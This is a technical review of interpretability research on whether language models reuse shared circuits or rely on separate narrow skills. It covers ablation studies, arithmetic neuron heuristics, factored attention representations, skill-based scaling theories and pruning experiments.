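In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) ran the ablation part of this test on five language models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, each with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They used six tasks: two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, the names task, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and two sets of school science questions, one easy and one hard.

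For each of 1,000 examples per task, the researchers listed the 10 per cent of units that they estimated mattered most. A unit belonged to the task's circuit if it appeared in at least half of that task's lists. They did this once with heads and whole MLP layers as the units, and once with single MLP neurons. They then calculated reuse, the average share of an example's list that belonged to the task's circuit.

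| Measure | Heads and MLP layers | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse across examples of one task | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Overlap between the circuits of different tasks | 56% on average | Near zero for most pairs |
| Extra accuracy lost when a task loses its own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

A model uses much the same components for every example of a task, but it also uses much the same components for every other task. Removing the circuit for logic harms addition about as much as removing the circuit for addition does. Li and Subramani conclude that shared components need not mean a shared algorithm, and they apply this to earlier reports of reuse, including the study of names and colours by Merullo and colleagues. Merullo and colleagues have a good answer, because they also redirected particular heads and improved the model's choice of colours as predicted.

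The choice of method also matters. Li and Subramani repeated the analysis with a second way of estimating importance, which gave a reuse of 78.4 per cent and an extra loss of 5.4 points for components. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 23 per cent, less than half the overlap between the circuits that the first method found for two different tasks.

Some of the overlap arises because the models have so few MLP layers. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 MLP layers, and its addition circuit consists of 24 MLP layers and no heads. If the method picked 24 of the 26 layers at random for each task, the circuits would still overlap by about 86 per cent. The measured overlaps in the two Gemma models range from 62 to 100 per cent. A model that loses nearly all its MLP layers will probably fail at any task, so ablations in these models can't show whether the tasks share anything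 specific. There are also too few MLP layers outside the circuit for a properly matched random control.

The analysis of Llama-3.2-3B is more informative. All six circuits shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP layers and three were heads. One head attends mostly to the marker at the start of the text, which receives surplus attention in many models. Another attends to whatever the task is about, with 34 per cent of its attention on the digits in addition and 47 per cent on the names in the names task. A head like this would appear in almost any pair of circuits.

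Addition was also the only task with clearly separate components. When Li and Subramani removed only the components in the addition circuit that were missing from another task's circuit, addition lost 95 per cent of its accuracy and the other tasks lost 25 per cent. For each of the other five tasks, removing the components exclusive to its circuit harmed other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more.

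### Neurons that change from example to example

The neuron circuits look like much better evidence for separate skills. They barely overlap, apart from those for the two sets of science questions (35 to 56 per cent), and removing a circuit mainly harms performance on its own task.

Near-zero overlap can still exceed chance. In Gemma 2 2B, the addition circuit has about 850 of the model's 240,000 neurons and shares an average of 25 with another task's circuit. Random circuits of the same sizes would share about nine. Tasks with so little overlap can also depend on each other's neurons. Four of the six tasks in this model lost between a quarter and a third of their accuracy when another task's neurons were removed.

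The low reuse within a task is harder to interpret. A median of 3.9 per cent means that two addition problems mostly depend on different neurons. The model may have no general procedure for the task, or it may use the same procedure each time while many of the neurons hold the content of the example, such as a particular name or number.

An experiment on the names task supports the second explanation. Li and Subramani repeated their analysis of Gemma 2 2B using features instead of neurons. Removing the 256 features that recurred across examples left accuracy at 100 per cent, but removing each example's most important features sharply reduced the probability of the correct name. The important features therefore differ between examples, as they would if they represented the names themselves.

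*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found a similar pattern in Pythia models. Circuits for one copying task varied with the frequency band of the inputs, but they shared a core that contained most of the induction heads (all of them in Pythia-1b). Circuits with different components can therefore carry out the same procedure.

Li and Subramani also followed reuse through the pretraining of OLMo-2-1B, using checkpoints its developers published from training on about 4 trillion tokens. Here they measured whole components and applied a stricter rule that a component had to appear in 95 per cent of a task's examples. Reuse was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, at 44 to 67 per cent depending on the task. Later in the main stage of training, it fell to 7 to 19 per cent for addition and 19 to 26 per cent for names.

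The decline might mean that the model comes to process different examples of a task differently, as it would if it were learning narrow rules. This is doubtful for addition, because the model could hardly add until a final stage of training on selected data, when its accuracy rose from 2 to 37 per cent. Early in training, a model may process all inputs alike because it has not yet learned to distinguish them. The decline for the names task is more meaningful, since removing that circuit already did specific harm after 9 billion tokens of training.

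### Shared heads that keep information apart

One attention head can contribute to two tasks without mixing their information. A network's internal vectors have many dimensions, so the head can write each task's information along its own set of directions, with the two sets at right angles to each other. The head then appears in both circuits, even though neither task uses what the head writes for the other.

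*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (ICML 2026) demonstrates this in transformers with a known target computation. The training sequences combine several independent hidden processes, as if each token reported the states of two unrelated traffic lights. To predict the next token, the network must keep a running estimate for each process.

*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) found that transformers trained on such data represent each process in its own small subspace, at right angles to the others. They do so even when the vectors have more than enough dimensions for other arrangements.

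The ICML paper asks whether the heads that update these estimates are separate too, and finds that they need not be. Let Aʰᵢⱼ be the attention that head h at position i gives to position j, xⱼ the vector at j, and Wʰ the matrix that determines what the head writes. If P_f keeps only the part of a vector in the subspace of process f, the update to that process is

$$\Delta_f = \sum_h \sum_j A^h_{ij}\, P_f W^h x_j$$

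Correct predictions determine only the sum of the heads' contributions. If a process needs an update of 3, two heads could contribute 3 and 0, 1 and 2, or 5 and −2. A head may therefore handle one process alone, share it with other heads, or contribute to several processes. Which arrangement develops depends on the data, the number of heads and the course of training.

In such a network, ablating a shared head would harm the prediction of both processes, and possibly of no others, so the head could look like a shared step even after a control with an unrelated task. Researchers can distinguish a shared step from separate signals in the same head by patching only the part of the head's output that lies in one subspace. The weak similarity between carry and borrow signals in the networks of Quirke and colleagues may reflect the same arrangement.

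Computations can also spread over several heads in a language model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a model's weights into simpler pieces that each seem to have one role. Most of the pieces that determine where attention goes have weights in every head of their layer, and none is confined to a single head. The paper calls this weak evidence of distributed computation, since a non-zero weight may have little effect. But if computation is distributed in this way, heads may be the wrong unit for measuring how much two circuits overlap.

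MLP layers raise the same problem. One way to study it is to build networks in which the answer is known. Evan, a researcher in the MATS training programme, wrote simple programs for four tasks, two of them about parentheses, and trained transformers to run several of the programs through one MLP layer. During training, he swapped activations between two inputs and penalized the network whenever its answer differed from the program's answer after the same swap. A second penalty kept the unused components from affecting the result.

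By design, the circuits overlap completely at that MLP layer, whether or not their programs share a step. Researchers could therefore use the networks to measure how often a test wrongly identifies a shared computation when the circuits share only a location. Evan did not check whether individual neurons in the layer serve several tasks.

Low overlap can also mislead, by making a shared algorithm look like separate ones. *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, also from ICML 2026, compares networks trained separately on the same task. Networks trained on the same Markov chain carried out the same computation in nearly orthogonal subspaces. One network might similarly run the same algorithm in different places for two tasks.

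### The case for narrow rules

The best evidence for separate skills comes from what individual neurons do. Nikankin and colleagues studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, using problems with numbers up to 300 and single-token answers.

In Llama3-8B, patching identified a circuit that accounted for 96 per cent of the model's performance on problems it answered correctly. The circuit needed only about 1.5 per cent of the neurons in each middle and late MLP layer, a total of 3,200 for each operation. The researchers matched 91 per cent of these neurons to at least one simple rule. Some neurons respond when a number in the problem or the answer falls within a range, contains certain digits, or leaves a certain remainder when divided by a given number. Others respond when the two numbers in the problem are equal or, in division,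 when the answer belongs to a small set.

To test a rule, Nikankin and colleagues removed all the neurons that followed it. Accuracy fell from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that fit the rule, and by less on other problems. They then chose which neurons to remove for each problem. As the heuristics account predicts, removing neurons whose rules applied to the problem reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number whose rules did not.

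The rules also don't seem to be left over from an early stage of learning. In checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, rules that survived to the end of training already accounted for 79 per cent of the heuristics' contribution on average. At every stage, removing 25 suitable neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. The researchers found no sign that the rules replaced a general algorithm or were replaced by one.

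This is serious evidence for the isolated-skills claim. Each neuron links a pattern in the input to a set of outputs, much as a stimulus is linked to a response. These rules also explain why 226 + 68 and 31 + 5 depend on different neurons, since the two sums fit different rules.

However, the list of rules may fit too easily. A neuron counts as following a rule if the problems that activate it most match the problems that fit the rule by at least 60 per cent. For a rule such as "the first number is even", half of all problems fit, so an unrelated neuron would reach 50 per cent by chance. For a rule that covers a range of ten numbers, the chance match is only about 3 per cent. It would help to know how many unimportant neurons the same list can describe.

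Mistakes are also hard to explain on this account. On average, more rules applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, though one might expect it to fail where few rules apply. The difference was that the rules gave the correct answer slightly less total support.

Later work describes similar evidence differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix represents numbers partly as points on circles, and a neuron that reads a circle with a period of ten would respond to numbers with the same last digit. Researchers who examined that neuron alone would see what looks like a separate rule, but if they included its neighbours it would look like part of an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues accept that the heuristics may rely on such periodic features, but regard these features as only part of the mechanism. They also caution that models that read numbers digit by digit might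 work differently.

### Rules that several operations use

Nikankin and colleagues report that the neuron circuits of any two operations overlap by 54 per cent on average, and treat this as low enough to analyse the four operations separately, although chance would give less than 1 per cent. If overlap is measured as a share of the two sets combined, two sets of 3,200 neurons that overlap by 54 per cent have about 2,240 neurons in common, which is 70 per cent of each set. The statement that roughly 45 per cent of each operation's neurons are unique to it therefore can't be taken literally. The figure is probably the share of the combined set that the two operations don't have in common.

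The operations share earlier steps as well. In Llama3-8B, all four operations use the same three attention heads, which respectively copy the first number, the operator and the second number to the end of the prompt. The 20 heads in the multiplication circuit include all six from the subtraction circuit. This overlap is weaker evidence, because the model has to move the numbers however it does the arithmetic.

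Neurons in the first MLP layer add information to each number, for example that it is near 170 or ends in 8. The architecture guarantees that addition and subtraction share some of this processing, because the model processes the 226 in "226 − 68" before it reaches the minus sign.

The 2,240 neurons in the later layers are different, because they act after the model has read the whole problem. Heuristics shared at that stage support the idea that a model's knowledge consists partly of narrow patterns, but they count against the isolated-skills claim, which also requires each skill to have its own patterns. If one neuron supports answers between 150 and 180 in both addition and subtraction, the two skills share a computation, even if it is simple. Claude 3.5 Haiku similarly reuses addition features in tables and citations.

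General-purpose machinery probably doesn't explain so much overlap. Li and Subramani found that neurons important for addition were mostly unimportant for logic, names and science questions, though the models and methods differ between the studies, so this is only a rough control. The amount of overlap also depends on how it is measured, and *Modular Arithmetic* found much less between addition and subtraction.

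It is also unclear whether the shared neurons follow the same rule in each operation. Nikankin and colleagues matched neurons to rules separately for each operation, so a neuron could respond to large answers in addition and to equal numbers in subtraction. Researchers could select neurons that follow one rule in both operations, remove them, and test the model on additions and subtractions that fit the rule and on ones that don't. If the heuristic is shared, the removal should cause errors mainly on problems that fit the rule, in both operations. Testing the model on an unrelated language task would show whether the damage is more general.

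### Skills learned one at a time

The theory of discrete skills also supports the case for separate skills. According to *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023), the theory assumes that networks learn the most useful skills first and that how often they use each skill follows a power law.

These assumptions lead to predictions about how error falls as networks grow or train for longer. Let the kth most common skill have a frequency proportional to k^(−α), with α above 1. A network that has learned the first n skills still makes errors on the rest, which add up to an amount proportional to n^(−(α−1)). The number of skills is proportional to the number of parameters N. If each skill also takes a training time inversely proportional to its frequency, n grows with the number of steps S as S^(1/α). Therefore

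$$\text{error} \propto N^{-(\alpha-1)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{error} \propto S^{-(\alpha-1)/\alpha}$$

With α = 1.5, ten times as many parameters would cut the error to 32 per cent of its original value, but ten times as many steps would cut it only to 46 per cent.

According to *Physics of Skill Learning*, the theory predicts the effect of size well but usually underestimates the effect of training time. The paper's alternative, the Domino model, drops the assumption that each skill's learning time depends only on its own frequency. It gives the same exponent for size and training time, which seems closer to published results. The paper doesn't claim the model is complete, and both models fail when α is 1, where they predict no gain from larger networks. But the theory's underestimate of the effect of training time suggests that skills are not learned independently, even if they are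 discrete.

Skills can also appear independent during training even when the network has no separate parts for them. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) treats skills as completely separate and accurately predicts when a two-layer network learns each one, although nothing in the network keeps them separate. The paper suggests this works because common skills develop so much sooner than rare ones that they hardly interact. A sudden improvement on one task is therefore poor evidence that the task has its own circuit.

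It is also uncertain whether the skills are discrete. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that language models usually improve gradually, and that a smooth underlying process might explain this more simply than many small jumps would.

### Attempts to cut out a single skill

If skills were separate, researchers should be able to keep one and delete the rest. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) tested this, and also whether a network can learn a hard skill without easier ones.

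Their tasks extend the odd-or-even problems from the 2023 theory. Each basic task uses four particular bits out of 64, and a combined task uses all 16 bits from the four basic tasks. There are about 635,000 ways to choose four bits from 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16.

The researchers trained 40 networks with two hidden layers on the four basic tasks and the combined one, and 27 of them learned the combined task. None of the 40 networks trained on the combined task alone learned it within 2 billion examples. Training on the basic tasks probably helps because the first layer finds the four basic answers and the second combines them.

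Networks with one hidden layer can't work in those two stages, but 19 of 40 still learned the combined task, though more slowly, so the basic tasks must also help in some other way. Michaud and colleagues describe the problem as contrived and point out that people train many useful narrow systems on narrow data.

For the deletion test, they trained networks on two families of tasks that used different bits. Each family had three basic tasks and a task that combined them. They then removed the neurons that mattered least to one family's combined task and briefly retrained the network on that task. In many cases, even after the heaviest pruning that left the network able to do this task, it could still partly do the other family's combined task, but in other cases it lost that ability. The result depended heavily on the random starting weights.

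The two families would gain little from sharing computation, because they depend on different bits and could at most use the same final step to combine their answers. Their entanglement is therefore weak evidence that they share computation. They may be entangled only because nothing in training favored keeping them apart.

Training with the group lasso did separate the two skills. This penalty sums the lengths of the neurons' weight vectors, which pushes entire neurons to zero. After 10,000 more training steps on one combined task, the researchers could prune more heavily and could no longer recover the other task. This shows that one skill can survive without the other, but not that the two were separate beforehand, because the extra training reorganized the network.

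The researchers tried to reduce Llama-3.2-1B, a language model, to only its ability to predict Python code. They pruned either the parts with the lowest estimated importance for Python or parts chosen at random, then retrained the model on Python. After moderate retraining, both versions performed equally well. If the model had one set of neurons for Python and another for everything else, pruning by importance should have given a lasting advantage.

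This is evidence against a simple division of the model by skill, but predicting Python probably uses much of what the model has learned, since code contains English comments, names and arithmetic. The importance estimates were only moderately accurate, and retraining could have rebuilt whatever random pruning destroyed.

Michaud and colleagues ask whether a model's general ability comes from many task-specific circuits or from one unified algorithm. If it comes from separate circuits, it should be possible in principle to transfer the relevant ones to a small specialist model, whereas with a unified algorithm, a specialist may never match the general model. Their pruning results fit the second view, but they also fit a model with many separate computations spread over the same neurons. The researchers didn't measure what the pruned Llama could still do outside Python, which would have shown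 how much of its other abilities was lost with the parts they removed.
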